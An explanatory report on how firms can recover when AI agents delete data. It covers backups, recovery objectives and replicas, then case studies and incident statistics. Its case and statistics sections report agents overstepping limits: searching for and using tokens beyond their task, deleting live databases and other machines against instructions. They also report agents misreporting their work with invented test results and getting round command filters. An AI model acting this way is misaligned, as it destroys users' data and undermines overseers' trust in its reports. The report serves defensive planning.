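# Designing business systems to recover when AI agents destroy data

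## What it means to lose business data and to recover it

Data recovery means restoring a computer system to a correct state after its data has been destroyed or damaged. For decades, businesses planned for disk failures, fires, software bugs and human error. Since 2025 they have also had to plan for AI agents, because several have deleted a company's live database and some also deleted the backups. How much a company can recover depends largely on decisions it made long before the loss, such as where it stored its backups and who can delete them.

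An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, issuing commands and calls to other software. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to act with. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together in agents that write code. A user types a task, and the scaffolding, which the paper calls a harness, passes it to the model. The model answers with a tool call, such as a command to run in the computer's shell. The harness runs it and returns the output, and the model produces the next call. This sometimes continues for hundreds of rounds. The agent has the privileges of the person who started it, so if a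 programmer can delete the customer database from her laptop, an agent she runs there can too.

By February 2026, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, agents could work for hours on their own, and people were using them to write code, manage e-mail and calendars, and buy goods. An agent's mistakes can therefore affect quite different systems.

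### What a small firm has to lose

Suppose a ten-person firm sells booking software. Its system takes 600 bookings a day, at a steady 25 an hour. The system's state is the data it holds at a given moment, and the most obvious part is a database of bookings, customers and prices.

The rest of a firm's data is in files, infrastructure definitions and accounts at other companies. The files include uploaded pictures, invoices and the program's own source code. Infrastructure definitions, which are easy to forget, are text files listing the servers, networks and databases that the hosting provider should run, so that a tool can rebuild them. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud*, guidance from Amazon's hosting business, tells customers to back up configuration and code along with the data, because a firm that has to rebuild its servers from memory may well miss its deadline for getting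 back to work. The accounts at other companies handle the firm's payments, e-mail and calendars. The firm can change the data there, but it doesn't control the machines or decide what history they keep.

A single booking can leave a row in the database, a charge at the payment provider, a confirmation in the customer's inbox and an entry in a calendar. Sooner or later two of these records will disagree, and the firm needs a rule for which one to believe. The system whose copy counts as correct is called the system of record. *Derived Data*, part of the O'Reilly textbook *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, describes it as the system that "holds the authoritative version". *Authoritative Data Source*, a US Department of Energy definition for data about people's identities, likewise treats the authoritative system as the most accurate when two systems conflict.

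The booking firm's database is the system of record for who booked which hour, and the payment provider is the system of record for whether money moved. This works well until the database has to be restored to last night's state. It is then still formally the authority on bookings, even though it is missing every booking made since.

### Four kinds of destruction

Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large systems, classifies data loss into 24 types by combining six root causes (from user action to site catastrophe) with two scopes, wide or narrow, and two rates, sudden or gradual. That checklist suits a company with Google's range of problems. A small firm recovering from damage by an agent can simply classify the loss by where it occurred, since that largely determines which remedy can work.

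An agent can delete the storage that holds a database. Hosting providers keep a customer's database on a volume, a kind of virtual disk, and let the customer delete the volume with one call. At the hosting company Railway, the call is volumeDelete, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The call goes to the provider and bypasses the database software, so permissions set inside the database can't block it. It also deletes everything else on the volume, including the database's log of recent changes and any backup files. Recovery then requires a copy stored somewhere the same credential can't access.

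A deletion command run inside the database leaves the storage intact. DROP removes a table, TRUNCATE empties one, and DELETE removes the rows that match a condition, or every row if there is no condition. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) distinguish these commands from the platform calls above and measure the commands' effects. They scripted 22 typical mistakes, from dropped tables to careless updates, and ran them without AI on four widely used databases (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). Without preparation, none of the four could undo a mistake once it had committed the change (made it final). Depending on the database, 15 to 18 of the mistakes permanently destroyed protected rows.

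Some databases can restore a dropped table before the deletion is committed. PostgreSQL and SQLite do so if the user cancels the transaction (the group of commands that take effect together) containing the DROP. MySQL and MariaDB commit a DROP immediately, so cancelling does not bring the table back.

With the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes, the permanent losses in this experiment fell to zero. Kaya and colleagues took the backup right after loading the data and allowed no legitimate changes between the backup and the bad command. Their result confirms that the vendors' procedures work, but a real firm could still lose everything its customers did since the last copy. Restoring the data to the moment just before the bad command requires a log of changes as well as a copy.

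An agent can also damage data without deleting any. Suppose it mishandles a time zone and moves every future booking by one hour. The database accepts the change because 15:00 is as valid a value as 14:00, and no alarm goes off. Wrong data that causes no error, and that people find late or never, is called silent corruption. The nightly backup copies the wrong hours, other records pick them up, and staff act on them. In a study of 19 data recovery efforts, Google found that the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion that came to light weeks or months after the faulty software went live.

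Language models can do this sort of damage even while doing ordinary clerical work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make a series of 20 edits to documents from 52 professions. The edits came in pairs, the second reversing the first, so a faultless model would end with the original document. By the end, the three best models of early 2026 had corrupted a quarter of the content on average, more through a few severe errors than through many small ones. This figure should not be read as an error rate for databases, because in the main experiment the models rewrote whole files instead of changing single rows, and 17 of the 19 handled Python code without loss. But it does show that a firm checking for this kind of damage would be looking for documents that are mostly correct.

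The remaining kind of damage occurs in outside systems. An agent with the right accounts can refund charges, delete calendar entries or e-mail a cancellation to everyone who has a booking next week. Restoring the database reverses none of these actions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write that state back without another person stepping in. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An e-mail to a customer fails the last condition as soon as it arrives. The firm can send a correction to offset the first message but cannot erase it, and some customers will have made other plans by then.

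There is little research on this last problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 of 435 works included a rollback mechanism of any sort, and that undoing outside effects, such as a payment, was rarer still.

### How much a restore loses, and how long it takes

The booking firm backs up its database every night at 02:00 and keeps the copy away from the live system. One day at 14:00 an agent deletes the database. The firm restores the copy, which works, and finds itself at 02:00 again. Twelve hours have gone, and at 25 bookings an hour that is 300 bookings. The loss is simply

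bookings per hour × hours since the last good copy = 25 × 12 = 300.

If an agent destroys the data at a random moment, a firm with nightly backups loses twelve hours of data on average, as in the 14:00 example. If the agent does so just before the next backup, the firm loses almost 24 hours of data, or nearly 600 bookings. The longest stretch of recent changes a firm is willing to lose is its recovery point objective (RPO). AWS notes that backup frequency determines what RPO a firm can achieve, so nightly backups mean an RPO of about 24 hours in practice. Hourly backups would reduce the worst case to 25 bookings, and backups every five minutes would reduce it to about two.

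The word "good" in the formula matters a lot for silent corruption. Suppose the agent shifts the booking times on Monday at 14:00 and a customer complains on Friday at 14:00. The last clean copy dates from Monday at 02:00. Restoring it would discard 108 hours of business, or 2,700 bookings, to repair the ones the agent changed. No firm would do that, so it has to take the old values from that copy and merge them into the current database without changing the week's new bookings, which is slow and delicate work. It also needs to still have Monday's copy, which depends as much on how long it keeps backups as on how often it makes them.

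The other measure, the recovery time objective (RTO), is the longest time a firm accepts being without the system. While the booking database is down, 25 customers an hour can't book, so a four-hour restore turns away another 100. Those customers may come back in the evening. The 300 are worse off because they have a confirmation, and perhaps a charge on their card, but the restored database has no record of them.

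NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* normally sets the RTO below the maximum tolerable downtime of the business process, because people still have to reprocess data after the machines are running again. For the booking firm, that would mean finding and re-entering 300 bookings. The guide chooses an RTO by balancing the cost of a longer outage against the cost of the equipment needed for a shorter one. That balance differs between organisations, so a government department with a standby site and a firm of ten people will arrive at different RTOs.

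### Why a replica is not a backup

Hosting companies sell database replicas, which appear to offer an RPO of nearly zero. A replica is a second running copy of the database that receives every change made to the first copy, the primary, almost immediately. If the primary's hardware fails, the replica takes over and the firm loses almost no data.

Replication also copies deletions, so, as the handbook chapter from Google puts it, "replication and redundancy are not recoverability". *Replication as a Backup Solution*, a page in MariaDB's documentation, warns that an accidental or malicious DROP DATABASE or TRUNCATE TABLE will reach the replica as well. AWS gives a typical delay of under a second for one of its products, even between distant regions, so an operator would have less than a second to notice the mistake and cut the connection. Replication also copies mistaken edits, such as a booking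 shifted by an hour.

Replicas can still help in some cases. If the agent deletes the primary's volume through the hosting provider, no DROP command reaches the replica, so a replica on another volume may survive if the agent's credential doesn't also cover that volume. Unlike a replicated database, Amazon's file storage service, S3, keeps the replicated copy by default when someone deletes the original file. Making backups from a replica also avoids slowing down the primary. But a replica can't replace those backups, because it is designed to hold the state from a moment ago, and recovery requires the state from before the mistake.

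### When an agent gives the command

The 02:00 copy restores in the same way whether a person or an agent deleted the database, but an agent changes the firm's odds of recovery, first because of what it can access. The blast radius of a command or credential is everything it can destroy. At Railway, for example, a customer can create a token (a long password for programs) that opens either a single project or every project in the account. If the booking firm keeps its database and nightly copy in one account, an agent that finds the account-wide token could destroy both. The firm would then lose every booking it has ever taken, rather than only the 300.

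An agent also uses a genuine token that the firm itself issued, so it doesn't have to break in, as an intruder would, and risk setting off an alarm. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's systems treated an agent's delete request like one from a customer's own deployment scripts. This is what one would expect, since nothing in the request was irregular.

Agents are also fast. The next command can follow within seconds, while anyone who might have stopped it is busy elsewhere. A person who drops the wrong table usually realizes it at once and calls a colleague, but an agent may take the result as progress and carry on, or try to repair the damage and make it worse. Abdelwahab describes agents similarly. He is writing for a company whose own interface deleted volumes immediately and without an undo, so he has some reason to emphasize the agent's role, but an agent may fail to recognize its mistake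 no matter who is to blame for the loss.

Recovery starts when somebody notices the loss. If an agent empties a database, the firm will hear about it within minutes. If the agent removes one small client's bookings and reports that the cleanup went well, the client may not call until a week later. By then, a firm that keeps only seven nightly copies will have overwritten the last copy that contained the bookings.

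## How agents have destroyed data, and how much came back

Two data losses from early 2026 have public records detailed enough to follow step by step. In both cases, the owner had backups but found after the deletion that they seemed to be gone too. The owner got the data back because the hosting company still had a copy.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". The company kept its database at Railway. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

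The fullest account of the events is a second-hand post on bubbles.town, a blog aggregator. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test environment when it found mismatched login details. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, searched for a token that would allow this, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Someone had created that token to add and remove custom web addresses. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database.

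The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account, including the ability to delete databases. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

The agent used the token to send a single volumeDelete request for a volume that belonged to the live system. Railway's interface required no confirmation and did not check whether the volume belonged to the test environment or the live system, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

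The backups seemed to have been deleted along with the database. According to the incident database, Railway stored a volume's backups inside the same volume, so the newest snapshot left to restore was three months old. A firm with 600 bookings a day would lose about 54,000 by going back three months. Abdelwahab says instead that the old interface the agent used performed a cascading delete, which removes a record and everything attached to it, and that this made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Either way, a customer looking at the dashboard would have found nothing recent to restore.

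The three-month figure no longer applies, because Railway recovered the database soon afterwards. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used. The most likely source is the "disaster backups" he describes, which Railway keeps off site for every customer in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Alternatively, the ordinary backups may still have existed and only looked deleted. An off-site copy that no customer's token can reach would protect other customers too, whereas backups that Railway had marked as deleted but not yet erased would have saved PocketOS only because someone acted in time.

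When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a detailed admission of fault, which Crane described in the subtitle as "Confessed in Writing". The admission is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model composes such a text afterwards, in answer to the question, and the text may not match whatever produced the earlier step. The scope of the token and the request to Railway are firmer facts, and more useful ones, since PocketOS and Railway could have changed both beforehand.

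### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On the evening of 26 February 2026, an agent deleted DataTalks.Club's online course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Alexey Grigorev describes the incident in unusual detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) and faults himself for it.

He managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that builds servers, networks and databases from infrastructure definitions. Terraform keeps a "state file", a list of everything it has built. On each run it compares the definitions with the list and creates whatever is missing. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list.

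Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS and put it into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. His agent, Claude Code, had recommended keeping the two separate. At about 22:00 he let the agent run Terraform on a new computer. The state file, which lists the resources Terraform already manages, was still on the old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked why, and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

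Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder, including the state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform.

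When the agent could not finish the job through the command-line tool, it proposed terraform destroy as "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, who believed the list held only the duplicates, so he let the command run. The command removed the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers that spread traffic among them.

A person working alone could have made the same mistake, since each step was defensible and the one that led to the loss was swapping a file. But with the agent doing the work, the owner didn't see the swap, so he was approving commands based on an understanding that had been correct a few minutes earlier.

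AWS took an automated snapshot of the database every night at 02:00, but Grigorev's console showed none. The event log listed the latest backup as complete, but clicking the entry opened nothing. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan under which AWS promises to reply within an hour during a live outage, which adds about 10% to his bill. AWS replied after about 40 minutes and confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots. Its staff then found one snapshot on their side that his console did not show. The engineer on the call could not restore it, so they passed the case to an internal team.

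The snapshot appeared in the console about 24 hours after the deletion, and Grigorev rebuilt the database from it. One table held 1,943,200 rows. If this was the snapshot from 02:00 on the day of the accident, it was 21 hours old when the agent ran the command, and a firm taking 25 bookings an hour would have lost 525 bookings. Grigorev writes that all the homework assignments were visible but doesn't say whether they included submissions from that last day. If AWS had found nothing, he expected to improvise something for the course in progress and lose the older courses for good.

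AWS had no apparent obligation to keep that snapshot, and he spent a day not knowing whether it would work. He now runs every Terraform command himself and restores a backup each day as a test.

### Replit and OpenAI

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that builds and hosts apps, deleted the live database of the business community SaaStr. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software, and after the user had told it many times not to make changes without permission. The agent also misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

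Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the case offline to test the reported cause, which was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search during a code freeze. The tests and the live site use the same database, a fact mentioned in the project's notes. Running the tests, as any programmer would to check a fix, recreates one table and wipes 1,206 live records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. In a control version that differed only in using a temporary database for the tests, the records survived all 15 sessions. The code freeze applied in both versions, but it often failed to protect the records unless the tests had a separate database.

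OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on testing published with the model, describes a deletion of OpenAI staff's own work. A user had authorized the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated on a larger one. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed their running processes and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine, meaning work not yet saved to the project's history, might be lost. It stopped after the user objected.

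| Case | What the agent deleted | Credential or authority | Copy that survived | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Live database and, as far as the dashboard showed, its backups | Railway token for the whole account, found in an unrelated file | A complete one, probably off site | Railway |
| DataTalks.Club | Database, snapshots, servers and network | Grigorev's own access to AWS | One snapshot, hidden from the customer | AWS |
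| GPT-5.6 Sol | Processes and working folders on three machines | Permission to delete three different machines | Perhaps none of the uncommitted work on one machine | Nobody known |

First reports of such cases often get a detail wrong. Wang and colleagues traced 253 reported incidents to the most detailed source they could open and corrected 76 of them, usually a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources. One was a headline claiming that an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

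### What larger collections add

The cases above concern live systems at companies. Zhong and colleagues studied a larger set of mostly smaller accidents, in which coding agents damaged or leaked files on a user's computer. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were bug reports and complaints filed on GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destruction. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed the agent's labels.

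The damage figures come from 207 of the reports, of which 158 describe confirmed harm and 49 describe demonstrated attacks. They exclude the other 83, which describe flaws without a demonstrated effect. Each percentage also excludes reports that don't mention the point in question.

Agents deleted data in 39% of the cases and overwrote it in 44%. The remaining 17% were leaks of passwords and other secrets. Overwriting included emptying files and replacing source code with placeholder text or real data with generated data. An overwritten file still exists under its old name, so a check for missing files would not detect the damage, and the next backup would copy the damaged version.

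In 68% of the cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognized the harm and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account, with invented test results or recovery steps. A firm therefore can't rely on the agent's own report to learn of a loss. Users were much better at noticing, and 83% did so immediately. Another 10% found out later, when a short backup history would not help them. The last 8% never noticed, typically because credentials had been stolen silently.

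Of the cases whose outcome is known, 23% ended with all the data permanently lost and 17% with part of it lost. Another 31% were easy to repair, and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. The examples suggest recovery depended mostly on whether a copy existed before the agent started. Programmers who had committed their files to git, a tool that keeps every committed version, could restore them with one command. Work done since the last commit and personal documents without a backup were lost.

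The 40% is not a reliable estimate for company databases because it describes files on individual computers. It also includes leaked credentials, which a backup can't make secret again. People may also be more likely to post about a loss they couldn't undo than about one they fixed quickly.

The study also shows why precautions failed. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. In half of those 56, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text when the software condensed a long session. Wang and colleagues describe an e-mail assistant that was told only to suggest deletions, lost that instruction in this way, and then deleted more than 200 messages. Filters that block dangerous commands can also fail, because an agent that is blocked from using rm, the usual command for deleting files, can delete the same file with a line of Python. Some accidents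 involve no disobedience. One agent, trying to remove a file named "~", deleted the user's entire home directory because "~" is also the shorthand for that directory.

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues, only from GitHub, across 13 code-model projects. They used three language models to narrow these to 789, then read those and confirmed 547 safety failures. Data loss occurred in 170 of these, or 31%. They rated 326 of the failures high or critical in severity, and over 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing, setup or configuration, which are the jobs a small firm would hand to an agent first. Zhong and colleagues used many of the same kinds of issues, so the two totals overlap to an unknown degree and can't be added.

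Wang and colleagues collected incidents up to October 2026 and, after checking them, kept 199 in which an action chosen by an agent caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Many were demonstrations by security researchers. Of the 72 that caused harm in practice, 62 had no attacker, and 32 were data losses, the largest group. The most common cause, with 23 cases, was a wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder. DataTalks.Club is one of these cases. The next most common, with 21, was "unchecked authority", where a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit.

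*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes another collection, of 487 events from 2022 to 2026, which required a source and a verbatim quotation for every record. Real harm occurred in 184 events, or 38%, but that share reflects how many records came from researchers more than how dangerous agents are. Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations account for 285 records, only five of which involved real harm. The other 202 records cover attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involved harm. A registry with fewer demonstrations would show a much higher share even if the same harm had occurred.

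Cyera, a company that sells data security software, has also published a count. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) used a language model to sort 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 188 in which an autonomous system harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved. They classified 137 incidents as real-world damage. Deletion was the largest type, with 65 cases in the report's text and 69 in its chart. The text is slightly more credible because its four types add up to the stated 137, while the chart's add up to 138. The counts of hidden corruption differ more, with 23 cases in the text and 29 in the chart.

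Halamish and Tokarev argue that requiring approval for irreversible actions would cover most of the deletions. This is plausible for a case like PocketOS but less clear for DataTalks.Club, where the owner watched the agent propose the command and let it run. Cyera also has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need more controls, although its researchers acknowledge that their cases skew towards public, dramatic incidents and that damage that leaves no trace is probably undercounted.

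The collections share many sources, and several include Replit's deletion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent samples would be. Still, data loss accounts for between 31% and half of the damage in each of the four that report it, and most of the practical harm happened without an intruder. A firm that had invested only in keeping attackers out would have been exposed to nearly all of these deletions.

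### What developers measure in the laboratory

Public reports lag behind model releases. Several newer models have since replaced the one PocketOS was using, so newer agents may be more careful.

OpenAI has published the longest series of measurements. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports how well four models avoid accidental destructive actions, with 1 as a perfect score. The score rose from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.90 for GPT-5.5, with 0.88 and 0.86 for the two models in between. A second test is closer to what went wrong at DataTalks.Club. After a long session, the agent has to undo its own changes without undoing those a simulated user made in the same workspace. The score for preserving the user's work rose from 0.18 to 0.57 over the same four models, but fell to 0.08 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had improved on the first test. A model can evidently become more careful about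 deleting things in general without getting better at telling its own work from the user's.

The next release, in July, did not continue the trend. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoidance, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same table, and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored 0.81 and 0.73. The comparison is complicated because OpenAI had previously tested and deployed its models with extra prompts urging caution, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without them. When the test also required the agent to finish the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 0.44. Their avoidance scores were nearly twice as high, so most of the failures on this stricter measure must have been unfinished or incorrect work.

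OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses a different test, so its figures can't be added to the earlier series. OpenAI tested the models in simulated office software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources meant to cause mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI added a confirmation policy, which tells the models when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell to 0.0% for the older models too. This is encouraging, but the policy depends on users reading what they approve. Zhong and colleagues point out that frequent requests lead many users to approve everything or switch the requests off.

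OpenAI also took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had each model produce a new final turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting all kinds of serious misbehaviour, not only data deletion. GPT-6 Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning more often, in 9.6% of tasks against 2.8%, which might make the improvement look larger than it is. The improvement remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

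However, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra more often than its predecessor for searching for credentials. In one example, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages. It destroyed nothing, but the agent at PocketOS reached the database in the same way, by searching for a credential when it lacked access and using the one it found. A firm that leaves powerful tokens in files gets little protection from a model that is only less inclined to delete data.

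Anthropic has published less about deletion specifically. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports that monitoring inside the company caught attempts to get around safety or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. All were aimed at completing the user's task. That figure excludes destructive mistakes an agent makes with legitimate access, as happened at DataTalks.Club.

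Developers usually design the tests they run on their own models. Wang and colleagues provide an outside check, with less reassuring results. They built 108 replications of reported incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in control versions without the hazard. The researchers later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of the replications, and it caused the harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same subset. Newer models do seem to avoid some of the old mistakes. The rates are high partly because each replication contained a hazard that had already led an agent to cause harm.

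The same experiments suggest that the agents fail because they overlook hazards that they can act on when warned. Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would drop the live database. Harm fell for all five models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell to 2%. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. But someone has to know about a hazard to write the warning, and Grigorev didn't know that the agent had swapped his state file.

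### Why there is no yearly rate

None of these sources can supply the figure a business owner would most like to know, which is the chance that an agent will destroy the firm's data in a given year. The collections include only accidents that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody counts the agents that finished their work without harm. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry can't support an estimate of how often agents fail.

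For the same reason, the growth in incidents is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found 63 eligible incidents in all of 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, and the number without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Halamish and Tokarev saw a jump starting in December 2025 and attribute it to agents that work with less supervision. That may well be part of the cause, but more people using agents, or more people posting about accidents, would produce the same increase even if each agent had become safer.

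In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra drew 34 flags in 54,218 tasks. At that rate, a firm that gives an agent 20 tasks on each of 250 working days, or 5,000 a year, would expect about three flags a year. But a flag might be a deleted database or a permission set too broadly. The tasks also came from OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI cautions against reading the results as a direct measure of safety elsewhere. The simulation covered only the final turn of each task, so it could have missed trouble at earlier steps. The number of serious losses a year could be far below three, though it could be close to one at a firm with an account-wide token in a forgotten file.

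The firm can estimate the other side of the calculation, the damage from a deletion, much more reliably. It can list what each credential can delete, check which copies would survive, and estimate the cost of losing the rest. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, an hour of this work would have shown that the owner controlled no copy that was certain to survive.

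## Recovery-oriented computing and the case for fast repair

A firm that can't estimate how often an agent will destroy its data can still prepare to recover quickly. Between 2001 and 2006, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built a programme called recovery-oriented computing around this idea. The mistakes then came from human operators, the staff who configure, upgrade and repair a running system. *Recovery Oriented Computing* (Patterson, Brown and colleagues, 2002) treats hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". Armando Fox, who worked on the programme at Stanford, called this outlook Peres's Law, after the Israeli statesman Shimon Peres, who said that a problem with no solution may really be a fact.

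### Availability and what it leaves out

Availability is the fraction of time a system is up and doing its job. It depends on the mean time to failure (MTTF), which is how long the system runs on average before it fails, and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Suppose the booking firm's system runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair. Its availability is 1,000 / 1,010, or 99.0%. If the firm halves the repair time to 5 hours, availability rises to 1,000 / 1,005, or 99.5%. If it doubles the time between failures instead, availability rises to 2,000 / 2,010, also 99.5%. Either improvement cuts yearly downtime from about 87 hours to about 44, so at 25 bookings an hour the firm turns away roughly 1,100 fewer customers a year.

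Most earlier research had tried to make failures rarer. The recovery-oriented computing programme chose to shorten repair time instead, partly because repair time is easier to measure. Stanford University's *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* (2003), a course page, points out that a team can measure repair time directly, while the time to failure can be as long as 120 years. Likewise, nobody knows how long a firm's agent will run before it deletes something important, but the firm can delete a test database and time the restore.

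Fox writes in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* that the best availability achieved in practice was the US public telephone system's 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year. He thought this level was impossible if people had to take part in every operational decision. PocketOS's 30-hour outage equals more than 300 years of downtime at that rate.

The availability formula stops being useful when no copy of the data survives. Repair then never ends, so the MTTR is infinite and availability falls to zero. In practice, the firm would probably reopen with an empty database. If that took an hour, the formula would give 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%, which is higher than the firm's score for a ten-hour restore that recovered every booking. The formula doesn't measure lost data, so a firm needs a recovery point objective as well as a target for repair time.

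### What human operators got wrong

The programme drew much of its evidence from the failure records of real services. In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) studied more than a hundred failures at three large internet services, which they call Online, Content and ReadMostly. They counted only failures that users could notice, and left out break-ins. Operator error was the largest cause of failure at two of the services, and the failures it caused often took much longer to repair than other kinds. At the third, ReadMostly, 76% of the failures were network problems.

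Hardware and software problems were more common than operator errors, but spare machines took over, so most of these problems never reached a user. At Online, 296 component failures led to only 40 service failures. Spare machines helped much less with operator errors because operators tend to change files that control the whole service, so a mistake affects every machine. A database replica has the same weakness: if someone drops a table, the replica loses it too.

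One of the losses happened to Content's database of problem reports during the study. Content was supposed to back up the database to tape, and it also copied the data to a second machine every night. The tape backup had not run for a year and a half, but staff gave the problem a low priority because the second machine still had a copy. One evening the disk with the original failed. Later that evening, an operator wiped and reinstalled the second machine without knowing that it now held the only copy. Like Grigorev at DataTalks.Club, the operator was relying on an understanding of the system that had recently become wrong.

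Fast repair is for the failures that prevention misses, but the study also supports prevention. Oppenheimer and colleagues examined 40 of Online's failures to see which techniques would have helped. More testing of the live system would have prevented or reduced 26 of them, and more redundancy would have helped with nine.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Restoring a backup loses every change made since the backup was taken. Brown and Patterson built an e-mail system, described in *Undo for Operators* (2003), that avoids most of this loss. They left an existing mail server almost unchanged, but added a storage system beneath it and a proxy in front of it. The storage system takes regular snapshots of everything, including the operating system. The proxy is a program that all the users' requests pass through.

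The proxy turns each request into a record called a verb. There are 13 types of verb, for actions such as delivering, fetching or copying a message. A verb describes what the user wanted in terms that will still make sense later. If a user deletes "message 12", for example, the verb stores a permanent identifier for that message, because the server may renumber the messages when the folder changes. The system saves the verbs in order in an append-only log, where it adds new entries without changing or removing old ones.

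Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter incorrectly, and it throws away good mail for six hours. Recovery has three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The operator restores the whole system to a moment before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** She corrects the filter. She can make any other change too, even replacing the mail software.
3. **Replay.** The system carries out the logged verbs again on the repaired server. The lost messages arrive a second time and get through the filter.

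A database's own log records the changes the database made, and firms use it for point-in-time recovery (rebuilding the database as it stood at a chosen moment). If the server was faulty, replaying those changes up to the present would bring the damage back. Brown and Patterson's system instead replays what users asked for. Its log also contains messages that the faulty server rejected, because the proxy recorded them before they reached the server.

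Replay can produce a mailbox that differs from the one the user saw. To detect this, the system keeps a fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. If a message the user had seen has changed or disappeared, the system puts a note in the mailbox with an apology and an explanation. It adds no note for messages that newly appear, since the replay was meant to recover them.

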